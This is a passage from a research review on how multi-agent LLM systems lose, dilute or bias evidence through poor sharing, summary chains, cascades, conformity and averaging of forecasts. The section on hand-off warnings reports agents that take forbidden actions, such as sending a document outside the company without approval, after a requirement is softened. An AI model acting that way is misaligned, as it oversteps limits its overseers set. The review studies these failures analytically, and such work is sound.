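The sampling formula can't fully explain these results. An agent that mentioned its private fact with probability 0.3 in every round would almost certainly mention it within 15 rounds, so longer discussions should solve the problem. But accuracy stayed low and may have fallen after 15 rounds, although three tasks are too few to be sure that it fell. Li and colleagues found that weaker models often agreed on an answer before the private facts came up. Gemini-2.5-Pro agents more often remarked that a point was new to them and asked for missing facts.

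Adding one dissenting agent helped some models and hurt others. It roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, presumably because the Gemini agents were already sharing their facts and the dissenter disrupted that exchange.

Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy from 16.7% to 51.4% in groups of three and from 7.2% to 32.1% in groups of four, but only from 1.7% to 2.3% in groups of seven. However, groups of six did better than groups of five, and each size above four was tested on only five tasks. Part of the decline also comes from larger groups having more facts to bring out, since each agent holds a private fact that the group needs. If each fact independently had a 70% chance of coming up, three agents would bring out all of theirs in 34% of discussions and seven agents in 8%.

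The researchers then used 18 tasks to separate sharing facts from reasoning about them. In one test, a program added all of an agent's facts to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarized the discussion after every round. They also tested a two-stage protocol. In the first stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that matter for the decision and gives one reason the leading answer may be wrong. In the second, each agent summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. The protocol doesn't tell agents that their information differs.

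| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Two-stage protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| First messages contain all facts | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tested |

The last row is strong evidence that these agents could use the facts but did not share them. The protocol's gains are large, but they may be smaller across the whole benchmark because the starting score on these 18 tasks was unusually low. With ordinary discussion, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% on them, compared with 55.0% on all 65 tasks.

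A newer model has the same problem. Imel and colleagues ran HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, with its reasoning mode turned off. The groups' majority votes were right 24.6% of the time, while the model alone with all the facts was right 89.7% of the time. Agents stated only 1.7% of private facts in full, though they may have shared somewhat more in paraphrases, which this figure leaves out. Given only the transcript of a discussion, the model chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% when it had no notes. The transcripts lowered its accuracy because they mostly contained the misleading shared facts.

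Asking Llama 3.1 8B agents to state their evidence before recommending an answer raised the accuracy of a reader of their group transcripts by 31 points. The same instruction had no detectable effect for Qwen2.5 7B groups.

### Evidence that agents share but underweight

An agent can state its evidence clearly and still have too little influence. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents a classic exercise about surviving a crash landing on the moon. Each team ranked 15 items by usefulness, and its error was the total distance between its ranking and NASA's. One agent on each team received expert information about the items, while the others relied on what they already knew.

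The teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small older models. The teams' error was 79% larger than the expert's when the prompt didn't identify the expert, and 82% larger when it did. In a similar exercise about a fire on a yacht, the figures were 56% and 59%. Telling the teams who the expert was made no clear difference, so their main difficulty was using the expert's knowledge rather than identifying the expert.

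In one discussion of the moon exercise, the agents debated how high to rank a heating unit. The expert explained that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent called these valid points, then proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors, with correlations of 0.55 in the moon exercise and 0.69 in a third exercise about electing a student president. Teams that deferred to their expert had smaller errors. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, but the larger gap in bigger teams fits that explanation. Compromise works much like averaging, which dilutes an expert's estimate even when agents don't talk to each other.

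Compromise also has a benefit. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's result barely changed.

The student president exercise is a hidden profile. In one version, each agent had private information about a different candidate. Telling the agents who had information about which candidate reduced the team's excess error from 66% to 17%. Agents may share more when they know who has which information, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because both figures have standard errors of about 17 points.

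On standard AI benchmarks, teams beat the best single model on four of five tests when the prompt named the strongest agent for each question. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they won by 60% to 52%. The comparison slightly favors the teams, because no single model was told which model does best on a question. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% even when teams know who the expert is, but that figure describes teams that did not know, and it compares them with an ideal team that answers correctly whenever any member does. The evidence that teams do worse than their expert even when they know who it is therefore comes mostly from ranking exercises with small models.

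Evidence can also lose influence because fewer agents stated it. Imel and colleagues gave models a list of all the facts from a discussion, each tagged with the agents who had stated it. Only one agent held each fact supporting the right answer, while all four held the misleading facts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with the tags and 97.2% without them. It gave more weight to facts tagged with four names, although all four agents had received the same fact from the researchers. In the strait example, a note that four agents describe the route as normal could outweigh one agent's report of a naval exercise, even if all four relied on the same shipping bulletin.

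### When agents pass on a probability without the evidence

Asking each agent for a probability could work in the strait example, because the signs are independent and a careful combiner could recover the 75% from the five estimates and the base rate. Chu and Shen (2026) show in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* that in other cases, even exact probabilities can leave out decisive evidence.

In one example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the supplier delivered. The two types are equally common. Whichever type it has seen, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and delivery match. Combining these reports gives no further information about whether they match, but sharing the connector types would give the answer.

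Chu and Shen measure what the probabilities leave out as follows:

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Here Y is the outcome, S is what all agents know, P is the set of exact probabilities they report, and U is their private evidence. H is the remaining uncertainty about Y. The loss Δ is zero when the agents' evidence is independent given the outcome, as with separate sensors on one machine. In the connector example, Δ is one bit, which is all the initial uncertainty about Y.

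In a larger version of the connector task, a reader model given the product details was right in all 60 cases, while combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-27B, the measured loss from sending probabilities closely matched Δ in all nine settings. This model's individual estimates were accurate, so the loss came from the format of the messages.

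Suppose a confrontation in the strait is likely only if a tanker convoy and a naval exercise fall in the same week. The logistics agent knows the convoy's week, and the politics agent knows the exercise's week. Neither date alone changes the estimated risk, so both agents would report the same probability as before, and no method of combining those probabilities could reveal the danger.

A question can help an agent choose what to send. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another agent a manual with 16 or 64 entries, then limited the length of their messages. The final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases when the agent with the manual had to write without knowing the code, and in all 100 when the other agent sent the code first. The advantage disappeared when a compact format let the whole manual fit in one message. In the earlier version of the strait example where the orchestrator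 rated the political risk as low, nobody had asked the agents about a blockade, so no agent had reason to think the warning sign it held was relevant.

### What disappears in a chain of summaries

Evidence raised in a discussion can still be lost or distorted each time one agent passes it to another. Researchers study this with a version of the telephone game, in which each player retells a message to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that a bias too small to notice in one retelling can build up over a chain of LLMs. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion built up similarly when models repeatedly translated a text, although stricter prompts and less random sampling reduced it.

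Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied which kinds of information disappear. They took a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and tracked 26 details in it as it passed through a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They repeated this 100 times.

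On average, 8.8 details survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, and the cost of the project usually did too. Vote counts and dates survived about a third of the time. Percentages, quotations, claims and hedges disappeared fastest. Half of the claims and hedges were gone after one step, so the loss matters even for a system with only one or two hand-offs.

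The details that vanished first in this article tended to be critical of the project. The researchers tracked seven claims, hedges and quotations, and by our count five of them express doubts about the project, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase. A reader at the end of the chain would know that the city was spending $4.7 million on libraries, but probably not that anyone expected the project to cost more. However, this is only one article. If another article praised a project cautiously and criticized it firmly, the same tendency could remove the praise.

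Minority arguments were also easily lost. When a text contained several arguments about a policy, those that people find persuasive kept 25% of their content after 100 steps, and weaker ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well. The weaker arguments mostly survived better when each was passed along alone, which suggests that they drop out because a summary can't include everything. The researchers expected arguments to be weak if they needed a longer chain of reasoning or came to mind less easily. A warning about a rare event may well have both disadvantages.

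In a study by Ghafouri and Ferrara, tentative texts became more confident as they passed along a chain, and emphatic texts became less so. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions' certainty ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start, and all ten ended close to 4.4. A chain like this might make "a blockade is conceivable" sound more likely and "a blockade is almost certain" sound less likely.

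People also lose important information when they summarize one another's summaries. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) found that repeated summarizing did the most damage to information about the outcomes and conclusions of scientific studies, while less important details often became more prominent.

Much of the loss of evidence comes from summarizing summaries. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked out rules and passed them on through several hand-offs. Across six models, most of the loss disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the original record instead of from the previous summary.

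### Warnings that no longer stop anyone

A warning can stay in the text and still lose its effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies hand-offs in simulated office tasks. In one case, a reviewing agent notices that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The hand-off note mentions this but describes the approval as a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

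The reviewing agent had correctly identified the problem in all 1,296 cases. The researchers changed only how the next agent learned about it.

| Hand-off | Requirement lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| States the requirement directly | 0% | 0% |
| Works the requirement into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly describes the task as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
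| Leaves the problem to someone else | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Passes through several rounds of compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In a follow-up test, agents with weakened notes chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding the missing condition reduced this only to 73.4%, while adding a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to zero.

The researchers chose situations that put pressure on the requirement, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary hand-offs fail. Every task also contained a real reason to stop, so the experiment could detect lost warnings but not invented ones. It does show that a factual summary can be accurate and still mislead. In the strait example, the politics agent might write "do not sign until someone has checked the naval exercise", and the orchestrator might shorten this to "a naval exercise is under way". The purchasing manager would then know about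 the exercise but not that someone must check it before the contract is signed.

### Layering in the Iraq weapons assessments

Human analysts have made a similar mistake. A 2004 report by the US Senate's intelligence committee criticized assessments of Iraq's weapons made before the 2003 invasion for "layering", in which analysts based new judgments on earlier ones without passing on how uncertain the earlier ones were.

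A final report can overstate the probability of its conclusion when each analyst treats the previous analyst's conclusion as a fact. Suppose one analyst thinks a factory is 80% likely to make a certain chemical. A second thinks that if it does, the chemical is 80% likely to be for weapons. A third thinks that if it is for weapons, the weapons are 80% likely to be ready for use. The chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%, but the final report gives 80%.

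A hand-off can hide an agent's uncertainty when it has room for only one answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent undecided between several possibilities has to pass on a single plan, query or value, which later agents treat as settled. The argument is conceptual, but *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports an example from a working system. The system's agents interviewed a person, extracted the information and answered questions about it, and their answers presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

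Layering exaggerated the danger from Iraq, where inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion. In the strait example, it could just as easily hide a danger. If the logistics agent writes that the route will probably stay open, and the cost agent treats this as a fact, the final report will understate the risk. The direction of the error depends on which uncertain conclusion is treated as fact.

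### When lost evidence becomes bias

Losing evidence makes a system less informed, but it biases the system only if the lost evidence tends to point one way. To test this, Imel and colleagues wrote 60 decision tasks, each with five facts that supported the right answer, three that supported a wrong one, and four that were irrelevant. They kept the facts the same but varied which ones all four agents knew and which only one agent knew. A program then cut a complete discussion down to a short set of notes, and a model decided from the notes.

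One note-taking method kept the facts that came up first, which were mostly shared ones. When the shared facts were misleading, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly only 11 to 31% of the time from these notes. When the shared facts supported the right answer and the private ones were misleading, they chose correctly 92 to 96% of the time with the same method. A method that kept the rarest facts had the opposite pattern, and over all the tasks it did no better than keeping facts at random. Accuracy depended on the balance of evidence left in the notes. In one task, a supplier had passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Notes that mention only the inspections are accurate, but leaving out the repair delay can change the decision.

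Everyone knows what usually happens, but each sign of a rare event tends to reach one specialist first, so the warnings are often private facts that support the same conclusion. Each specialist may have a sensible reason to leave its sign out. In the strait example, any one sign raises the risk of a blockade only to 25%, so each agent can reasonably conclude that a blockade is unlikely and that its sign isn't worth mentioning. A blockade becomes more likely than not only when all three signs are combined.

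The amount of bias depends on how the decision-maker interprets an agent's silence. Suppose each of the three agents' findings has a 30% chance of reaching the decision-maker. If agents report the absence of a sign as readily as its presence, and the decision-maker treats silence as no information, the forecasts average 26% in years with all three signs, when the correct risk is 75%. Forecasts that are too high in quiet years offset this error, as they do with the plain average of the five agents' estimates, so the system has no overall bias.

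Now suppose agents report only when they see a sign, and the decision-maker takes silence to mean there is no sign. In the example, the absence of a sign is half as likely in a year with a blockade as in a year without one (40% against 80%), so each silence halves the odds of a blockade.

| How the system handles findings | Average forecast in years with all three signs | Average forecast over all years |
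|---|---|---|
| Every finding gets through | 75% | 10% |
| 30% get through, silence counts as no information | 26% | 10% |
| 30% of signs get through, silence counts as "no sign" | 12% | 3% |

In the last row, the system forecasts a blockade about once every 32 years, although one happens every ten years on average. Every agent judged its own evidence correctly and said nothing false. The bias comes from treating unreported signs as absent. If the unreported findings were mostly reassuring, the same mistake would make the forecasts too high.

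## When does copying turn into bias rather than noise?

Evidence that reaches the other agents can still fail to influence the result, because agents also copy one another's answers. Copying makes the outcome depend on who answers first. If the first answers err in both directions equally often, the group is unpredictable but not biased. Copying causes bias when something consistently pushes the copied answers in the same direction.

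### How two answers can decide all the rest

In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of herd behavior. The models describe what is now called an information cascade, in which agents follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

In a simple model, agents take turns predicting whether a shipment will arrive late, and late and on-time shipments are equally common. Each agent has one private clue, which is right with probability q, and sees the earlier predictions but not the clues behind them. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own clue.

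The first agent predicts whatever its clue suggests. The second agent does too, because the first prediction can at most balance out its own clue. If the first two predictions match, the third agent knows of two clues pointing one way and at most one pointing the other, so it copies those predictions whatever its own clue suggests. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing new from the third prediction, and every later agent copies for the same reason. If the first two predictions differ, they cancel out, and the third and fourth agents are in the position of the first two.

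Each pair is right together with probability q² and wrong together with probability (1 − q)². Anything else restarts the process, so the probability that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is:

(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

If clues are right 70% of the time, the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. An agent on its own would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps. But adding more agents doesn't reduce the error further, because clues after the first matching pair don't affect the group's answer. A majority vote of 25 agents that answered independently would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

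These errors have no overall direction. The group calls 15.5% of late shipments on time and 15.5% of on-time shipments late, so it predicts the right number of late shipments in the long run. For any single shipment, though, a different set of clues could have led the whole group to the opposite answer.

### What gives a cascade a direction

Small changes to this model turn its noise into bias. The table shows the group's long-run errors when clues are right 70% of the time.

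| Situation | Late shipments called "on time" | On-time shipments called "late" | Share called "late" | Share actually late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 15.5% | 15.5% | 50% | 50% |
| First agent always says "on time" | 40.9% | 4.7% | 32% | 50% |
| Undecided agents say "on time" | 38.0% | 11.4% | 37% | 50% |
| Fewer shipments are late | 38.0% | 11.4% | 32% | 40% |

In the second row, the later agents mistake the first agent's fixed answer for evidence. An accurate agent could cause the same problem if it speaks first and has nothing to report, as the demand agent might in the strait example.

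In the third row, agents with balanced evidence say "on time", perhaps because predicting a delay would require more justification. A single early "on time" is then enough to start a cascade, while a cascade toward "late" still takes two matching predictions.

A skewed base rate has the same effect. If 40% of shipments are late, an agent with one clue for each outcome should say "on time", because that is more common. Every agent reasons correctly, and the group is right more often than one agent alone (78% against 70%), but it calls too few shipments late. The error rates are the same for any base rate between 30% and 50%, so even 49% would raise the share of missed delays from 15.5% to 38%. Real agents are less exact than these ideal ones, so the change would probably be more gradual.

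Copying makes no difference when the base rate is 10%, as in the strait example, because all five agents would vote "no" on a blockade anyway.

### How strongly LLM agents follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly LLM agents copy each other when neither answer is better. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026, but the figures below are from the preprint. The researchers gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' opinions, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

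Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. For nine of the ten models tested, this formula closely matched the probability that an agent chose the first opinion:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% of the others support an opinion, an agent with β = 1 chooses it about 60% of the time, and an agent with β = 3 chooses it 77% of the time. A large group stays divided if β is below 1. A group of N agents needs a β of at least about ½ ln N to agree completely in a reasonable time. That minimum is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

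In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed completely in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew. The largest group that could agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence at that size is limited because the researchers timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000.

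It is unclear why β falls in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, and linked the fall to the social setting. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the measurement with six models and instead attributes the fall to how models turn a long list of opinions into a count. If miscounting is the cause, agents that see a ready-made tally might keep copying strongly in much larger groups.

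Copying appears as noise in this experiment because the program randomly swapped the opinion names between rounds, so a model's preference for one letter could not favor either opinion. When the opinions were named "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" too strongly for the swapping to correct.

### When a lean and a majority conflict

In later work, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used opinions that models do have preferences about. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a lean, h, to the formula:

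P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

This is the same kind of equation Okawa used for debates. The lean is positive if agents favor the first opinion and negative if they favor the second. It was measured while agents could see the others' opinions, so it can differ from the preference an agent shows when tested alone.

Whether an initial majority can overcome the agents' lean toward the other opinion depends on the size of the majority and the pair of opinions. When groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", every run moved toward "gender self-identification". When 70% of the agents began with "biological sex classification", some runs ended on each side. When 90% did, almost every run stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups always ended up favoring renewable energy, regardless of the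 starting split.

In a large group, a majority can hold out against the lean only if h is smaller than a critical value. For β above 1, this value follows from the formula:

h_c = s − artanh(s)/β, where s = √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the critical value of h is about 0.27. An agent with h = 0.2 chooses its favored opinion 69% of the time when the other agents are evenly split. Yet a group of such agents can stay stuck with 94% supporting the disfavored opinion. If h is 0.3, the group returns to the favored opinion. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavored side, the critical value correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

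A temporary influence can therefore have a lasting effect. For the pair about gender and sex, adding 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 changed the majority opinion, and the change lasted after those agents left. For the energy pair, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect.

A group that can get stuck on either side produces noise if its starting majority varies at random from run to run. If the majority always starts on the same side, perhaps because every agent first reads the same reassuring bulletin, copying produces bias, which may even go against the agents' own lean. Groups that start evenly split are biased toward the agents' lean. Flint and colleagues found a similar pattern in the naming game, where the favored word always won in groups large enough for chance to cancel out.

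### Popularity among 168,480 agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested copying when agents have some basis for their own judgments. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. In Music Lab, people browsed 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, some of which showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

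The new experiment used 48 AI-generated songs and 13 models, with a separate population for each model. Each agent received a profile with an age, a country and favorite genres. It looked at all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, the researchers compared three conditions:

- **Independent:** 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices.
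- **Weak influence:** in eight separate worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order.
- **Strong influence:** in another eight worlds of 720 agents, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each world's recommendations departed from independent judgment. If p is a song's share of all recommendations in an influenced world and r is its share in the independent world, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over all songs. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical.

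On average, the LLMs' divergence was about nine times that of Music Lab participants under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Divergence was higher under strong influence for 12 of the 13 models, but the ratio fell because people's divergence increased by a larger factor.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, copied less. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as humans. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also diverged less, with a correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and a less certain −0.55 under weak influence.

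This seems to contradict the earlier finding that more capable models follow majorities more strongly, but the opinions in that experiment were meaningless letters, so agents lost nothing by copying. With song lyrics, a capable model can weigh its own judgment against the crowd's. The earlier study also used different models, all from 2024 or before.

#### Did popularity add noise or bias?

High divergence from independent judgment could come from either noise or bias. Suppose a song gets 2% of recommendations in the independent world. If it gets 0.5% in seven influenced worlds and 12.5% in the eighth, its average is still 2%, so copying has added only noise. If it gets 5% in all eight, copying has added a bias of 3 percentage points.

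At least a large part of the effect was noise. Hashemi and colleagues found that each song's share differed far more across the eight worlds than it did by chance among independent agents. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. For all 13 models under strong influence, the choices of a world's first 30 agents predicted the later rankings better than independent judgment did.

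Some of the effect could still be bias. In every population, songs that independent agents liked also tended to do well with influence. Strong influence made the songs' shares more unequal for all 13 models, and weak influence did so for 12. If the same well-liked songs gained in most worlds, copying consistently exaggerated the model's own taste. Comparing each song's average share over the eight worlds with its independent share would separate this bias from the noise.

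In Music Lab, later choices partly corrected earlier ones. In 15 of 16 worlds, people's choices matched independent judgment better in the second half than in the first. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. The LLM populations showed no consistent trend, and their average change under strong influence was close to zero. They might have corrected themselves over a longer period.

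#### Comparing the models with people

The comparison with people is rough because the two experiments differed. People listened to songs by real but unknown bands, chose how many to try, and could download them. The agents read lyrics, tried a fixed number of songs (four), and made recommendations instead of downloading. Letting agents try 12 songs reduced both divergence and unpredictability, so the number of songs tried affects the size of the gap between agents and people, though the main patterns remained.

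The human figures may overstate how much people copied one another. People tend to choose songs near the top of a list regardless of the counts, while most of the models had little preference for any position, so part of the human response to strong influence was a response to the order of the songs. Measuring how much of the gap between people and models comes from the models themselves would require a new experiment with people, using the same songs and tasks.

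Each population also ran on a single model. No song was objectively the right one to recommend, so the results show how agents copy each other in matters of taste, but not whether copying would make a forecast too high or too low.

### Deferring to majorities and leaders

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines two forms of deference in simulated work settings. In "majority sway", the more common view wins over better-founded minority views. In "authority deference", agents give too much weight to a designated leader.

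In the majority experiments, agents broadcast their messages to the whole group over several rounds, and a moderator synthesized the discussion. The majority view tended to prevail even when the moderator began with the opposite view. In the authority experiments, agents later in the workflow consistently abandoned plans that met the required standards once a colleague with apparent authority preferred something else. Some later checks also failed because the checking agents treated the authority's view as decisive.

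Huang and colleagues built each scenario to look for a particular failure. Their results show that these failures can occur in repeated trials, but don't measure how common the failures are in ordinary use.

Deferring to a leader discards the evidence the other agents hold. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If the other four defer to a leader, the group is right only 70% of the time. This only adds noise if the leader errs equally in both directions. But if the leader's errors usually understate danger, the group's will too, even if the other four agents are unbiased.

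Majority sway pushes results in a consistent direction if the same view starts out in the majority each time. This is likely in a hidden profile, where the shared facts favor a wrong answer. In the strait example, all five agents initially consider a blockade unlikely. If one agent combined the three signs and gave a high estimate, the other four might persuade it to lower that estimate.

### The case that debate doesn't change the average

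*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that debate has no built-in tendency to make agents more or less accurate. It proves this for a simplified model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. An agent with 7 counts for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one gives the right answer 70% of the time. After each round, it adds one count for every answer it sees.

Suppose this agent sees five answers from agents that are also right 70% of the time. On average, 3.5 of the five are right, so its expected belief in the right answer is (7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5), which is still 70%. In a single debate, its belief rises to 80% if all five answers are right and falls to 47% if all five are wrong. A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale.

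Under the theorem, copying adds only noise. Copying works like drawing a random ball from an urn of 7 red and 3 blue balls, putting it back with another of the same color, and repeating. Across many such urns, the average share of red stays at 70%, but after many draws the share in 95% of them is between 40% and 93%. The early draws have the largest effect, and that effect lasts. The unpredictability that Hashemi and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with the theorem, and only a repeated shift in one direction would contradict it.

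Debate can make a group's vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose five agents are independently right 70% of the time, so that a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If debate then brings them into complete agreement without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 70% of the time, because their errors no longer cancel.

This partly explains what Choi and colleagues found when they compared votes before and after debate. With five Qwen2.5-7B agents on seven benchmarks, voting without debate averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 74% for the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72% and 70%. Debate was slightly better on a few benchmarks, including one on professional medicine for the Qwen agents.

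The agents' average accuracy mostly stayed flat over the rounds, as the theorem predicts, but on formal logic questions the average for Qwen agents fell from 49% to 41% over five rounds. On arithmetic, the accuracy of Qwen agents' votes fell from 99% without debate to 67% after five rounds. This is well below the 81% that a single agent scored, so the loss of independence probably isn't the whole explanation.

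### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. This condition holds if all agents run on the same model, start with the same information and read everyone's answers. It fails when agents hold different evidence, as in the hidden-profile experiments. Choi and colleagues extend the result to groups of unequal agents by tracking a collective measure of belief instead of each agent's own. But the extended result doesn't account for new facts. When an agent reveals a decisive fact, the others have a good reason to move toward the right answer, and average accuracy can rise.

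Another assumption is that an answer's influence is proportional to the number of agents that give it. In the majority-following experiments, this assumption roughly holds near an even split when β = 1, but many models had a higher β. An agent with β = 2 chooses an opinion 69% of the time when 60% of the others support it, so small majorities tend to grow. This makes the group more accurate if most agents start out right, but less accurate if shared evidence has misled most of them.

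The theorem also gives every agent's answer equal weight, which the agents in the authority experiments did not do. Tone may also affect how much weight an answer gets. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which models conformed more when the other agents sounded confident. If agents state reassuring views more confidently than warnings, the reassuring views will carry more weight than their number justifies.

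Finally, adding counts treats right and wrong answers alike. The same review cites a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu, which found that models are easier to mislead than to correct. This imbalance can steadily move a group toward wrong answers. Suppose that in each round, 20% of the agents with the right answer abandon it and 10% of those with a wrong answer correct it. The share of right answers will settle at 10/(10 + 20), or one third, even if every agent starts out right.

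Choi and colleagues produced a drift in the other direction by preventing agents from changing an answer once it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in an ordinary debate. Their method requires someone who already knows the right answers, but any answer that agents are reluctant to give up could spread in the same way. If the manufacturer's agents rarely abandon "low risk" once they have said it, each round of discussion will move more of them toward that answer, whether or not a blockade is coming.

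## How can combining accurate estimates give a wrong answer?

A system of agents can be biased even if the agents never exchange messages, because the rule that combines their estimates can add an error. Averaging, voting, picking the lowest risk and multiplying risks together can all do this, even when every estimate is sound. The worked examples are invented, and all keep the 10% base rate for a blockade of the strait.

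### Averaging forecasts that rest on different evidence

Suppose the base rate of a blockade is 10%, and three agents each hold one piece of evidence that correctly raises their estimate to 30%. Each piece then has a likelihood ratio of (3/7)/(1/9), or 3.86. If the pieces are independent once we know whether a blockade is coming, together they multiply the odds of 1 to 9 by 3.86³, or about 57. That gives odds of 6.4 to 1, so the correct answer is 86%. Averaging the three estimates gives 30%, however they are weighted.

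The correct answer depends on the base rate and the three forecasts. If the base rate were 30%, none of the agents would have learned anything, and 30% would be right. If it were 50%, each agent would have found evidence that the risk was lower, and the correct combined risk would be 7%.

The correct combined estimate also depends on how much evidence the agents share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined estimate should stay at 2/3, but if each saw a different flip of the coin and both flips were heads, it should be 4/5. Each forecaster reports 2/3 in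 both cases, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which combined estimate is right.

The same applies to the three agents at the strait. If all three read the same insurer's bulletin, the correct answer is 30%. If two read the bulletin and the third has independent evidence, it is 62%. It is 86% only if all three have independent evidence.

#### The averaging theorem

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that if two or more calibrated forecasts sometimes differ, any weighted average that gives weight to at least two of them is uncalibrated and stays too close to the base rate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits related proofs to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera in 1995 and to Hora in 2004. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the theorem to forecasts of quantities, such as a country's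 economic output.

A short calculation shows why the theorem holds for two forecasts. Let Y be 1 if a blockade happens and 0 if it doesn't, let X₁ and X₂ be two calibrated forecasts, and let A be their simple average. Among all the cases where a calibrated forecast equals x, the event happens with frequency x. It follows that E[XY] = E[X²] for each forecast, where E stands for the average over all cases. Averaging this equation over the two forecasts gives:

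E[AY] = ½(E[X₁²] + E[X₂²])

If A were calibrated too, E[AY] would equal E[A²]. But squaring the average gives:

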